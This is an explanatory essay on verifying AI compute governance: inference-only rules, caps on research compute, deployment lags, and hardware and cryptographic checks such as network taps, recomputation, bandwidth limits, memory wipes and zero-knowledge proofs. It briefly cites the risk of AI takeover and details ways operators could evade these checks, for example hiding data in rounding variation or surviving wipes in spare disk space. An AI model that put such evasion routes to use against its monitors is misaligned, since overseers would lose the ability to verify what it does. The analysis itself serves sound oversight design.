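State A, which uses its million chips to serve customers, would satisfy an inference-only rule as long as its models were on the list, but it might far exceed a volume cap. State B, which uses all its chips for training, would satisfy the volume cap but break both of the other rules. A state that used approved models to design better AI systems would satisfy the inference-only rule but could break the share rule.

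### A million copies from one cluster

Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, compared with six in training. A model with 100 billion weights in use therefore needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Suppose a company runs it on 100,000 H100s. Chips usually achieve a lower share of their peak speed in inference than in training, because they write each reply one token at a time and spend much of the time fetching weights from memory. At 10% of peak speed:

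100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 10% = 10^19 FLOP/s

10^19 FLOP/s ÷ (2 × 10^11 FLOP per token) = 5 × 10^7 tokens per second

If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, or roughly 40 English words, a million copies can work at once. They don't need a million sets of weights. A set of this size takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and fits on three H100s, so the cluster could hold about 33,000 sets, each handling some 30 streams of work together. (The earlier figure of 90,000 copies on a million chips counted full sets of weights for a larger model.)

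A company that had just spent 90 days training a model on this cluster could run a million copies of it the next day. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites a 2024 estimate of "millions" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The paper treats the number of copies as a key parameter for governance because it affects how much effect a new model can have on the day it is ready.

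The same chips can do fewer tasks if the model uses more inference on each one. In Forethought's example, a model uses 100 times as much inference per task, so the same chips can at first do only 1% as many tasks. Developers have moved partly in this direction with reasoning models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that this shift could undermine laws that assume more pretraining is the route to more advanced AI.

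Even so, a million copies of a model working day and night are a large research staff. A government that feared State B's next training run might also have reason to fear what State A could do with the models it already had.

### Why few proposals cap the volume of inference

Explicit caps on the volume of inference are rare. None of the four sets of thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten compared includes one. The speed caps from Miotti and colleagues and from Aguirre come closest, but they apply to each cluster separately. Copies of a model don't have to exchange data while they work, so ten separate clusters of 10,000 chips can run as many copies as one cluster of 100,000.

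One reason is that most people who want to slow AI development regard inference for customers as harmless and think it should grow when research shrinks. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, would require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power, such as 70%, on inference for customers. A cap on the volume of inference would instead restrict this use, which would hurt customers and leave companies with spare chips that they would want to use for something else.

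A volume cap would also be hard to define. If it counted tokens, a token from a weak model would count as much as one from the most capable model. If it counted FLOP, companies could produce more under the same cap as they found ways to run their models with less computation. In either unit, a million copies of a model helping with homework would count the same as a million copies doing AI research.

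A narrower cap could apply only to the newest models, or only to copies doing research. This would restrict customers less, but inspectors would have to know which model was running or what it was working on. They need the same information to enforce inference-only rules and compute share rules, so such a cap would not be much simpler. A state that only wants to limit the total number of copies could limit the number of chips instead.

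### The case for starting with inference-only rules

The best-known plan that relies on an inference-only rule is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four others. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is mainly meant to explain and test policies the group recommends. For verification, *AI 2040* starts with inference-only checks and adds verified training later.

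This order makes sense because an inference-only rule is simpler to verify. Inspectors need to establish that a data centre's outputs came from a model on the list, which they can do by recomputing a sample of those outputs from the same weights and inputs. For a ceiling on training, they would need to add up computation over months or reconstruct a model's history. Cryptography may eventually provide another check. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a method for proving that a response came from a particular model, which the company thinks could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

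An inference-only rule would also make a pause in training much less expensive. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, David (in Somerville) (2026) points out that verification tools are not ready, so a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centres. With those tools, the data centres could turn back on for inference, and State A would keep all the customers it would lose in a shutdown.

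AI Futures Project suggests a stricter version of the inference-only rule as the first step for the United States. The government would require companies to use their computing power only for *external inference*, meaning inference for outside customers, and to leave any remaining chips idle. This would stop a company from using an approved model internally to design its next one, which an ordinary inference-only rule would allow. Staff could still work out ideas for themselves and would probably keep finding more efficient ways to run models. The group sees the stricter rule as a stopgap until regulators can allow some training again.

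Estimates differ on how soon the tools could be ready. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the technology in *AI 2040* is one to two years away. The LessWrong and Alignment Forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* looks at faster and cruder measures, such as unplugging cables between racks of chips and periodically erasing the chips' memory. Its author knew of no prototype that performed well enough for these measures, and considered it an open question whether governments could introduce them quickly.

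### What an inference-only rule gives up

In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) cautions against putting most technical and political effort into this one approach. Lui sees growing interest in it among people who work on verification. Lui does not call inference-only verification useless or argue for tackling training verification directly.

Under Lui's definitions, inference-only verification can support a coordinated global pause on training. Training verification is arguably harder but would let some training continue, for example by checking that a run stays below an agreed number of FLOP. Governments that had only inference-only verification would have to choose between a complete pause and unverified training.

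This matters especially for *AI 2040*, because in that scenario companies eventually train more capable models slowly and under supervision. If engineers neglected training verification during the pause, the parties would have to extend the pause or let training resume without adequate checks, and either could break the agreement. A government that had accepted a two-year pause might not accept a four-year one because the verification tools were late.

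A complete ban on training would also block useful work from the first day. A hospital could not fine-tune a model on its own records, and a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in a model could not fix it with further training. Some safety research also requires training. Because AI chips also run climate models and other scientific software, a literal inference-only rule would forbid work that has nothing to do with AI. Drafters could write exceptions, but each would need its own checks, and the rule would lose some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

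Starting with inference still looks reasonable if the alternative is to wait. Lui's warning is a good argument for also funding work on training verification now, since it will probably take longer.

### When outputs become training data

The line between inference and training is also less clear than the term "inference-only" implies. In reinforcement learning, the model changes only when its weights are adjusted. Generating attempts at a task is the same kind of work for the chips as answering customers, and it made up almost all of the computation for AlphaGo Zero.

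A list of approved models blocks part of this process. After each adjustment, the developer wants the improved model to make the next round of attempts, but that model isn't on the list, so the developer isn't allowed to run it on monitored chips. The developer can still use attempts by the old model, but these become less useful as the new one improves.

The old model's outputs may still be valuable as training data, and there could be a lot of them. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, judging by its size and training computation. At 5 × 10^7 tokens a second, the cluster in the example would generate that many in less than four days. Most of the text would be little use for training, but a developer could keep the best, such as solutions to problems whose answers a computer can check.

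AI Futures Project lists stockpiling data for later use among the biggest problems with an inference-only pause. When the pause ended, a company with a large store of graded model outputs could train faster than one without. A state with some unmonitored chips could use the data during the pause, while chips that inspectors had approved did the more compute-intensive work of generating it.

Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of growing inference depend crucially on how it is used. Inference that improves answers for customers raises the cost of deploying AI and would, among other things, reduce the impact of the first human-level models. Inference inside a lab can become part of a more elaborate training programme. Nobody can tell from the chips which of these is happening, because the difference depends on what somebody does with the output.

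AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to promise not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on customer data or anything else they retain from external inference. Without the first promise, a company could pay a customer to generate data, grade it and send it back. The group suggests that harsh penalties, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to enforce such rules, but it would prefer auditors with extensive access inside the companies.

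Those measures suit a government that regulates its own companies. They would be weaker between rival states, because a state that wanted to cheat could order its engineers to lie and punish anyone who talked. An international inference-only rule would probably have to limit what data leaves a monitored building or require operators to delete most outputs, either of which would inconvenience ordinary customers.

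### Reports on how companies use their chips

A compute share rule avoids some of this trouble by letting research and training continue on a smaller scale. The idea gained attention after July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for "pacing" automated AI development. Lifland, of AI Futures Project, defines pacing as delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability.

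Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that, as a first step, companies regularly report how they divide their computing power among uses such as AI research, safety research and external inference. Outside auditors would check the reports. A company could then prove to its competitors that it had slowed its research, whereas at present they would have to take its word for it.

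Lifland argues that almost every pacing rule short of switching off the chips requires companies to report how they divide their computing power, even if the rule doesn't mention computing power. Suppose a government forbids companies from using their newest model for research until they have tested it for three months. An auditor would have to show that none of a company's internal work ran on that model, and so would need to know what all that work was. Auditors have to confirm that the computing they can see follows the declared division. They also have to confirm that the company isn't using computing they can't see, which requires a full inventory of chips.

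The argument is persuasive about cheating, though Lifland gives it only medium confidence. But some rules may not need to separate research from other work. Inspectors enforcing an inference-only rule, for example, would need to recognise approved models but could ignore what customers and staff do with them.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how a company might produce the figures. It would log every job its chips ran and measure each in *GPU-hours* (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). Each entry would record the type of chip, when the job ran and who was responsible for it. For research, the company would also log the code and datasets. For inference, it would log which model ran, how many tokens it processed and whether the output fed into training. It would keep transcripts unless it had promised a customer not to retain data. If an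 AI agent started a job, the log would link the job to the agent, so that an auditor could trace a large experiment back to the process that launched it.

The company would next convert the hours on different chips into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI models and human reviewers would sort the jobs into those that advance AI capabilities and those that don't, and estimate how much computing power went unused. Dean and Larsen suggest that the company publish the share of computing power in each category every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

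They illustrate the result with invented figures for a company before and after it slows down:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities work falls from about two thirds of total computing power to a fifth, and most of the difference goes to serving customers. A company with 100,000 H100s would have 20,000 for training and experiments combined. A training run that took 90 days on all 100,000 chips would take about 450 days on those 20,000, with none left for experiments. A low enough share can therefore partly substitute for a ceiling on training runs.

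### How accurate the reports could be

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method would withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure. That figure is an estimate for a proposal they published quickly, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail.

If the 6% refers to a company's total computing power, its importance depends on the size of the cap. A company that reported using 20% for capabilities work might be using 26%, which is 30% more than it declared. The AI Futures Project's suggested minimums of 70% for external inference and 25% for safety research would leave only 5% for capabilities, which is less than the 6% error.

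An error of 6% would also be too large for enforcing a low limit on training. A company with 100,000 H100s has 33.6 million GPU-hours in a fortnight, and 6% of that is about 2 million. At 40% of peak speed, those hours could supply nearly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. So the reports would be more useful for confirming that a company had greatly reduced its research than for ruling out a single forbidden training run.

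Dean and Larsen seem most worried that a company could do research on computing power outside the audited pool or label research as something else. Neither requires an explicit lie, since managers under pressure to meet a target may interpret the categories generously. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to state that they are doing neither, in a document with legal consequences. They would begin with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and move to documents that carry real liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect chief executives and boards would then check their figures carefully to avoid signing a false statement.

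Companies would also publish short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that they had classed as non-capabilities work, chosen at random with probability proportional to the computing power each used. If a tenth of the computing power classed this way had really gone to capabilities research, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. Readers would still have to recognise it from the company's own description.

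States might want more than a company's auditor can offer. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to computing records, code and internal messages. The inspectors could compare a job's label with what engineers had written about it, which would make mislabelling riskier. But a rival's officials would be reading a company's most valuable secrets.

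### The meaning of "capabilities"

Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely. Clear examples include training more capable models, generating data for them and running experiments to improve algorithms. Many other projects are harder to classify. Building a tool to catch mistakes in AI-written code might be safety research, but the same tool could supply the scores for reinforcement learning and make the next model a better programmer.

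They respond by defining the category broadly to include any work that advances capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. They think the exact boundary is unimportant as long as companies can't use the work outside it to make large capability gains. The broad definition should make it harder to disguise ordinary research as safety work. But a cap would then also restrict some useful safety research, and reviewers would still have to judge what counts as a large gain.

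AI Futures Project's earlier proposal is meant to avoid that judgement. Companies would have to spend a minimum share on "transparent" safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that did capabilities research in this category would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so. An auditor would mostly need to check that the company had published its work.

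The drawback is that a company might keep its best models and code out of research that it had to publish, and safety research on weaker systems may be less useful. The group suggests starting at about 5% of computing power, a share small enough to do little harm if all of it went to capabilities, and moving towards 25% if the arrangement works. The incentives could be different between rival states. A government that was behind would welcome the publication of its rival's research, while the leader would see it as giving away its advantage.

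Limiting the share of computing power used for capabilities work also doesn't cap the amount. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips cuts that share from 66% to 20% while doubling its stock of chips every year. After about 21 months it will have as much computing power for capabilities work as it had before the cut. Equal shares also give states unequal amounts. If each may use 20% of its chips for research, a state with a million chips gets 200,000 and a state with 100,000 gets 20,000. The smaller state might think the rule would keep it behind, and the larger one might favor the rule for that reason.

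### The software overhang

Lifland objects that delaying large training runs while leaving research alone would create a *software overhang*, a store of better methods that researchers have developed but not yet used in a large run, even though such a delay may seem simpler to define than a share rule. Suppose states ban runs above 10^26 FLOP for two years while training efficiency keeps tripling each year. The first large run after the ban would achieve what would have taken nine times as much computation when the ban began. The ban would have postponed progress and then released much of it at once, without society having seen any of the models in between.

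The unused methods could also spread during the ban, and Lifland worries that China could steal them or that other developers could get them some other way. A stolen algorithm is far smaller than model weights and can be just as useful to someone with enough chips.

Other designers of pacing rules also worry about sudden jumps. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that companies wait before using a new model internally but would let them keep training its successor, partly to avoid an overhang. OpenAI's recent jump in pretraining may be a small example of an overhang's effect, if gw is right that it came from applying two years of research at once.

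Limits on research computing would shrink the overhang, because researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Some ideas need little or no computing power to test, and a company that had to ration its experiments would probably choose them more carefully. A two-thirds cut in research computing could therefore slow progress by much less than two thirds. Chips would also still accumulate during the delay, which would make the eventual jump larger.

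Lifland still identifies a real gap in limits that apply only to training. A share rule covers experiments and post-training as well as large pretraining runs, which is an advantage over the limit on pretraining perplexity that OpenAI's chief scientist suggested. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a perplexity limit would be good, but less good than other pacing proposals.

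### How much delay a cap might buy

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use the term for a period of very fast progress after AI begins doing most AI research. The estimate depends on a model of how computing power and AI labour turn into new discoveries, and nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. Dean and Larsen think a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to negotiate a more durable agreement.

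A constant share also slows progress too early. AI Futures Project notes that most of the extra time comes while AI systems are still relatively weak, but that it would be more valuable later, when the risks are greater and the systems could help more with safety research. Officials could lower the share as models improved, but they would need a reliable measure of capability that companies couldn't easily manipulate.

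The most discussed alternative is a *deployment lag*, under which companies may use only older models for AI research. AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Annawang proposes a shorter wait, which starts at 10 days and could rise to 90. A lag restricts companies more the faster AI improves, and has little effect if models barely change during the wait. People who doubt that progress will speed up may therefore find it easier to accept.

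In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps on research computing to be about as good as deployment lags or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more long-term benefits. They think the choice is close enough that advocates should push for whichever is more feasible. Both rules need records of what a company's chips are doing, so work on those records would not be wasted if governments later switched from one rule to the other.

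In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes that experts identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, policy would encourage it to move computing power and staff from that research to inference and new applications, or to research that makes models safer and society more resilient.

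IFP is more doubtful than AI Futures Project that automation will greatly speed up progress, and more worried about the downsides of slowing it. It says progress under its proposal might still be much faster than today's. Making the rule depend on thresholds could help people who disagree about the future reach a bargain, since anyone who expects the thresholds never to be crossed would expect to give up nothing by agreeing to the rule. But governments might find out that a company had crossed a threshold only after research had already accelerated, and they could not build an auditing system in a few weeks. IFP therefore wants the US government to start developing the tools now, including test facilities and a fully verifiable data centre.

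## How the use of AI chips could be verified

A rival government has little reason to believe an operator's log of what its chips do, even if the log is complete and accurate, and the operator won't hand over the customer data and model weights that would support it. Engineers are trying to build checks that work despite these obstacles. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a design for two rival states that both have excellent hackers. Cankaya published the draft partly to find its flaws.

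Suppose State A and State B agree that monitored chips may only run models from an approved list. State A operates a data centre and State B checks it. In a real agreement, State A would check State B's data centres in the same way.

### One request, from the customer to the audit

A customer in State A asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request travels along an optical fibre to a group of a few hundred chips. State B has supplied a *network tap*, a device that copies the traffic on this cable. The tap does not read the request and cannot detect where it begins or ends. It turns each batch of traffic into a hash, the kind of short identifying code that Shavit's scheme uses for model weights. It does the same with the chatbot's reply. State B receives only the hashes.

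State A will worry that the tap is secretly sending out more than hashes. State A therefore gets a copy of everything the tap sends and recalculates the hashes to check them. State A's device also receives the tap's signal and retransmits it with different timing, which removes any information hidden in the flicker of the light. State B gets a copy of the new signal so that it can confirm that State A did not alter the hashes.

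Both states have to trust only simple optical parts, such as a fibre splitter, which is two strands of glass fused together. Either side can inspect it under a microscope. Cankaya avoids any chip that both states would have to trust, because researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip without adding any visible part. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

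State A stores the original traffic and keeps a list of what each group of hashes represents, along with the model and software it used. Weeks or months later, State B picks some hashes at random and sends them over a one-way data link into a sealed facility inside State A's data centre. State A must then supply the traffic behind those hashes. It can't substitute more innocent traffic, because its hashes would not match those State B already has.

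The facility contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. In a step called *recomputation*, each cluster re-runs the customer's request on the model that State A says it used. The heavy computation can run on ordinary AI chips that nobody trusts. A small, simple computer gives these chips the inputs but withholds the output that State A claimed, so a sabotaged chip could not copy it.

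The clusters then check whether the work was inference, whether the model was on the list and, if the agreement requires it, whether the output shows a banned use. They compare results before any information leaves the room. If the results match and show no violation, State B might receive only a confirmation of the hashes it asked about, and it never sees the contract or the summary.

State A fails the audit if it can't produce traffic that matches a hash. If the re-run gives a different output, State A may have lied about the job, or something may have broken. If the clusters produce different results, they release no verdict and the two states investigate.

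Cankaya wants evidence about each piece of work because totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the share of computing power used for training, would reveal too little about covert development or banned uses. A treaty that only capped training might require less detailed evidence.

The design would also need guards, cameras and sensors to make sure that no data bypassed the tap, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks engineers should try to keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second rather than eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a trillion weights of one byte each would take about 250 years to leak out. However, a banned use of AI might need to send out only a few sentences, which this limit would not prevent.

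Cankaya hopes to add the equipment to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has built the whole system.

### Why a small sample is enough

State B cannot re-run everything, since that would take about as many chips as State A has. Suppose it checks a fraction f of the records and k of all the records are false. Each false record has a chance of 1 − f of escaping, so the chance that State B catches at least one is:

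1 − (1 − f)^k

If State B checks one record in a million and State A has falsified three million, the chance of detection is 95%.

Three million false records is a small share of a large operator's work. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a day. Three million is 0.018% of that, or roughly what 35 chips handle in a day. Because false records accumulate, an operator that falsified 100,000 a day would have a 95% chance of being caught within a month.

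Checking takes little computation. Checking one record in a million would mean 17,000 re-runs a day, and two chips could do this even if each re-run took ten times as much computation as the original. The number of checks also doesn't have to grow with the number of chips. If inspectors check 3,000 records at random and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of all the records are false, however many there are.

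Cankaya argues that this favours the inspector when the cheater wants to stay hidden. A government that wants to keep a treaty in force while breaking it can't freely try one way of cheating after another, because it has to avoid being caught even once.

The formula assumes that State A can't predict which records State B will choose, that a re-run always exposes a false record, and that each record represents a modest amount of work. Three million false chatbot replies involve little computation, but if each false record hid an hour of work by an H100 running at 40% of peak speed, the total would be about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Sampling also cannot find work that left no record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which describes the taps in more detail,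 does not cover undeclared computing hardware.

### Getting the same answer twice

A re-run is only useful if an honest record passes. An honest record could fail because AI chips round numbers as they add them, which makes the result depend on the order of addition. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits might add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. In a language model, such a difference can occasionally change the next token, and *Sable* (2026), a paper on proving that a model ran correctly, notes that one changed token changes all the later ones.

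*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), also by Cankaya, shows that software can predict these differences, even though they look random. An inspector has to know the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the work among chips, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chips processed together. Only the batch size changes while a model is serving customers, and recording it takes one whole number for each pass through the model. Cankaya tested the method on Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, with software that imitates a chip's rounding. Inspectors who use this method don't need chips identical to the operator's. However, the software is slow, and the test was much simpler than running a full data centre, where companies keep updating their code.

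Some recomputation methods allow small differences between the original and recomputed results, and test whether they are too large to come from rounding. One of these, called DiFR, can detect almost perfectly, from two output tokens, when an operator has swapped a model for a version compressed to 4-bit numbers. But unlike methods that require an exact match, these methods let a cheater hide a little data in the unexplained variation.

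Training is harder to re-run, because inspectors also need saved copies of the weights, as in Shavit's scheme. The chips in a training run also exchange far more data than Cankaya's taps would carry, and the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or sample the traffic inside it. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could re-run parts of a job if other rules made it impractical to fake the record. For instance, compute accounting could show that the operator had too little spare computing power to fabricate a convincing record.

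### False alarms and attribution

When a record fails verification, the mismatch does not show the cause. State A may have cheated, a stray particle may have flipped a bit in a chip's memory, or the audit software may have a bug. Cankaya points out that if State B routinely accepts technical excuses, State A can use them to hide cheating, but if State B treats every failure as a violation, the agreement won't last.

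More checks produce more false alarms. If the equipment wrongly failed one honest record in a thousand, 17,000 re-runs a day would produce 17 false alarms a day, or about 6,200 a year. The negotiators of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty were willing to overlook one or two slight breaches a year. To keep false alarms that low, the equipment could wrongly fail only about one honest record in four million.

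False alarms also weaken the argument that one detection is enough. With an average of 17 a day, the total would often vary by four or more by chance, so a few real violations would not stand out. State B could reduce the number of alarms by checking fewer records, but then State A could falsify more before being caught. Exact recomputation helps because an honest record should fail only when something has broken.

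The pattern of failures could help inspectors identify the cause. A failure caused by a fault in the audit facility should disappear when the clusters repeat the test, and failures caused by a damaged chip should be concentrated on that chip. Failures that persist and involve many chips would be harder to attribute to faulty equipment. The two states would have to agree in advance on how many failures to tolerate and what extra access inspectors would get at each further step. Cankaya calls for such a procedure but does not provide one, and it may be the least developed part of the design.

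The problem is most serious for rules about what people use AI for. Checking that a model is on a list gives a yes or no answer, but deciding whether a conversation helped someone build a weapon takes judgement. Cankaya suggests that AI models could read the selected records inside the sealed facility. One existing protocol allows its AI auditor to return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which protects the operator's secrets but gives a government little information for deciding whether to accuse a rival. A limit on training would avoid most of these judgements.

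Alarms can also leak information. A device in the facility could be rigged to fail a test in order to pass one bit to State B, so the parties would need to limit such failures too.

### Limits on bandwidth between racks

Some checks don't require re-running any computation. For example, inspectors can restrict the connections between racks of chips. This makes large-scale training very slow, because chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange updates to its weights. A model that serves customers mostly receives and sends text, so they may notice nothing.

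Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes capping traffic in and out of a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips at one gigabit (125 megabytes) per second in each direction. The company estimates that a rack processing text at full capacity would receive about 6 megabytes per second, and a rack processing many images would receive up to 60. Under the cap, an update of one byte per weight for a model with 60 trillion weights would take five and a half days to leave the rack, whereas a normal training run exchanges updates after every step.

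A cheater would use methods that exchange less data, but Lucid estimates that even then, training a model of this size would need at least 350 times as many chip-hours as usual, and more likely 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Lucid assumes such a model is about ten times as large as the biggest current ones. Requests would also go to racks at random, so that racks could not easily pass work to one another. The estimates came from an AI research tool, and nobody has yet built or attacked the design. They also depend on the cap, and raising it to ten gigabits per second would lower the minimum from 350 times the usual chip-hours to 35.

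The approach suits a high ceiling on training better than a low one. By Lucid's figures, a single rack can perform about 2.9 × 10^17 FLOP per second in training. At that rate, it could alone reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in 40 days. Lucid acknowledges that its guarantees are weaker for models smaller than the current frontier and for entirely new training methods.

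A big political advantage of bandwidth limits is that State B would not need anyone to examine State A's model weights or customer data. State A's companies would still have to reorganise their work. Their models could not browse the web or run code from inside the rack, so those tools would have to run elsewhere and send back the results. Fine-tuning and much research would have to move to other machines.

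### Memory wipes

A rack that trains in isolation has to keep its improved weights somewhere. If inspectors regularly make the operator erase everything and then reload only approved models, the training is lost.

The difficulty is proving that the memory is empty. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes an approach that Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, has begun to test. The inspector sends a starting number, and the machine calculates a series of numbers from it until they fill the memory. The inspector then asks for the numbers stored at random locations and allows about a thousandth of a second for each answer. In Amodo's test, the processor could do about 40,900 calculations in that time, but recreating a missing number would have taken at least 65,536. A machine that answers in time must therefore have been storing the numbers, which leave no space for anything else.

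The series takes a lot of computation because most of its numbers are used only to calculate later ones. Filling 130 gibibytes of memory with one long series would have taken about 61 hours. Amodo greatly reduced this time by dividing the memory into pieces and filling them in parallel. It estimates, from measurements on an H200 and a server processor, that wiping the working memory of a GB200 tray, one of the units that make up a rack, would take 43 minutes.

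Writing to disk is the slowest step. Amodo's one-terabyte test drive was advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 160 once its fast cache had filled, so filling the drive took more than an hour and a half. At that speed, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk would need over 24 hours. This estimate is extrapolated from one drive, and writing to several drives at once might shorten the time.

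It is less clear how much memory would survive a wipe. Amodo expects to keep this below one gibibyte by using a minimal operating system. But disks also contain spare capacity that a computer cannot normally reach, and one reader calculated from Amodo's figures that this exceeds 100 terabytes for a full rack. The complete state of a training run for a trillion-weight model takes up roughly 10 to 20 terabytes, so it could survive the wipe in that spare capacity. The obvious solution is to keep disks out of the racks, which would also shorten the wipe to 43 minutes.

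That may still be too slow for some purposes. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, developers could probably work around today's prototypes for checking inference, but stricter measures, such as a wipe every few minutes, would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible.

### Power measurements and features built into chips

The power-cable experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp could distinguish training from inference on a single chip. A more ambitious idea is to use power measurements to estimate the most hidden work a data centre could be doing. Every operation takes energy, so if a data centre draws more electricity than its declared jobs need, inspectors can ask what the rest was for.

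*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how tight that limit can be. It first considers an inspector who measures power draw and checks only the numerical precision of the declared work, then considers what further checks would add. The most useful further check is to re-run declared jobs and measure their energy use. Even between clusters with the same type of chip, these measurements are transferable only to within a few per cent, because energy use also depends on cooling and the chip's built-in software.

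In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, even 3% of the output is the work of 3,000 chips, which could perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. Operators can also deliberately change how much power a job draws from moment to moment. Power readings are therefore more useful for deciding where to inspect than for proving compliance with a low ceiling.

Chips could also provide evidence of how they are being used. Some contain a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that can sign a statement about which software is running. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the versions for AI chips available in early 2026 did not yet support jobs that use several chips at once, so they could verify a small test but not a large training run. Nvidia has indicated that a later generation will support such jobs. Even then, for the method to work between rivals, China would have to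 believe that no American company or agency could forge the signatures. The method is more promising within one country, where the regulator and the chipmaker have less reason to suspect each other.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

The sealed facility is the most awkward part of Cankaya's design because it brings State B's machines into contact with State A's secrets, and even a tiny leak could matter. A *zero-knowledge proof* could make the facility unnecessary. This mathematical technique lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. State A could prove that an approved model produced a certain output from a certain input, while keeping the weights and the conversation secret.

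The proofs take far more computation than the work they verify. zkLLM, a proof system for language models, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. The pass itself would take under half a second at 40% of the chip's peak speed, so the proof took roughly 2,000 times as long.

Checking only a sample of requests makes this computation manageable. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips out of a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, inspectors could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times as large, 1,000 chips could provide the same assurance if the computation per proof keeps growing as slowly with model size as it did in zkLLM's tests.

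Those proofs cover a simplified version of the arithmetic. In an informal test on very small models, proving a token with the chip's exact rounding took over a million times as long as producing it. Even at that speed, an operator that set aside 0.1% of its computing power for proofs could cover one token in a billion. The tester at first concluded that a cheater could smuggle out only a few gigabytes before it should expect to be caught.

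In the discussion that followed, specialists said that a proof about one token would also have to cover all the earlier tokens in the conversation, which could multiply the computation needed by another 10,000. The tester replied that the operator could publish hashes of the model's intermediate results as the model ran, so that each proof could begin where the last step ended. But each false step could then hide about 30 kilobytes of data, the size of the intermediate results for one token. The tester therefore raised the estimate of how much data could be hidden from gigabytes to tens of terabytes. The tester still thought this tolerable, but it is more than enough to hold the weights of a trillion-weight model, so the agreement would also need a strict limit on outgoing data.

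Newer methods may need much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the operator commits to a full record of the calculation and then reveals a few entries chosen for checking. It also describes a way to settle disputes between two computers when at least one follows the protocol. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the model's size, so doubling the model adds very few steps. A method like this might help when the clusters in Cankaya's sealed facility produce different results. Cankaya has since written that zero-knowledge proofs could be practical sooner than the June draft estimated.

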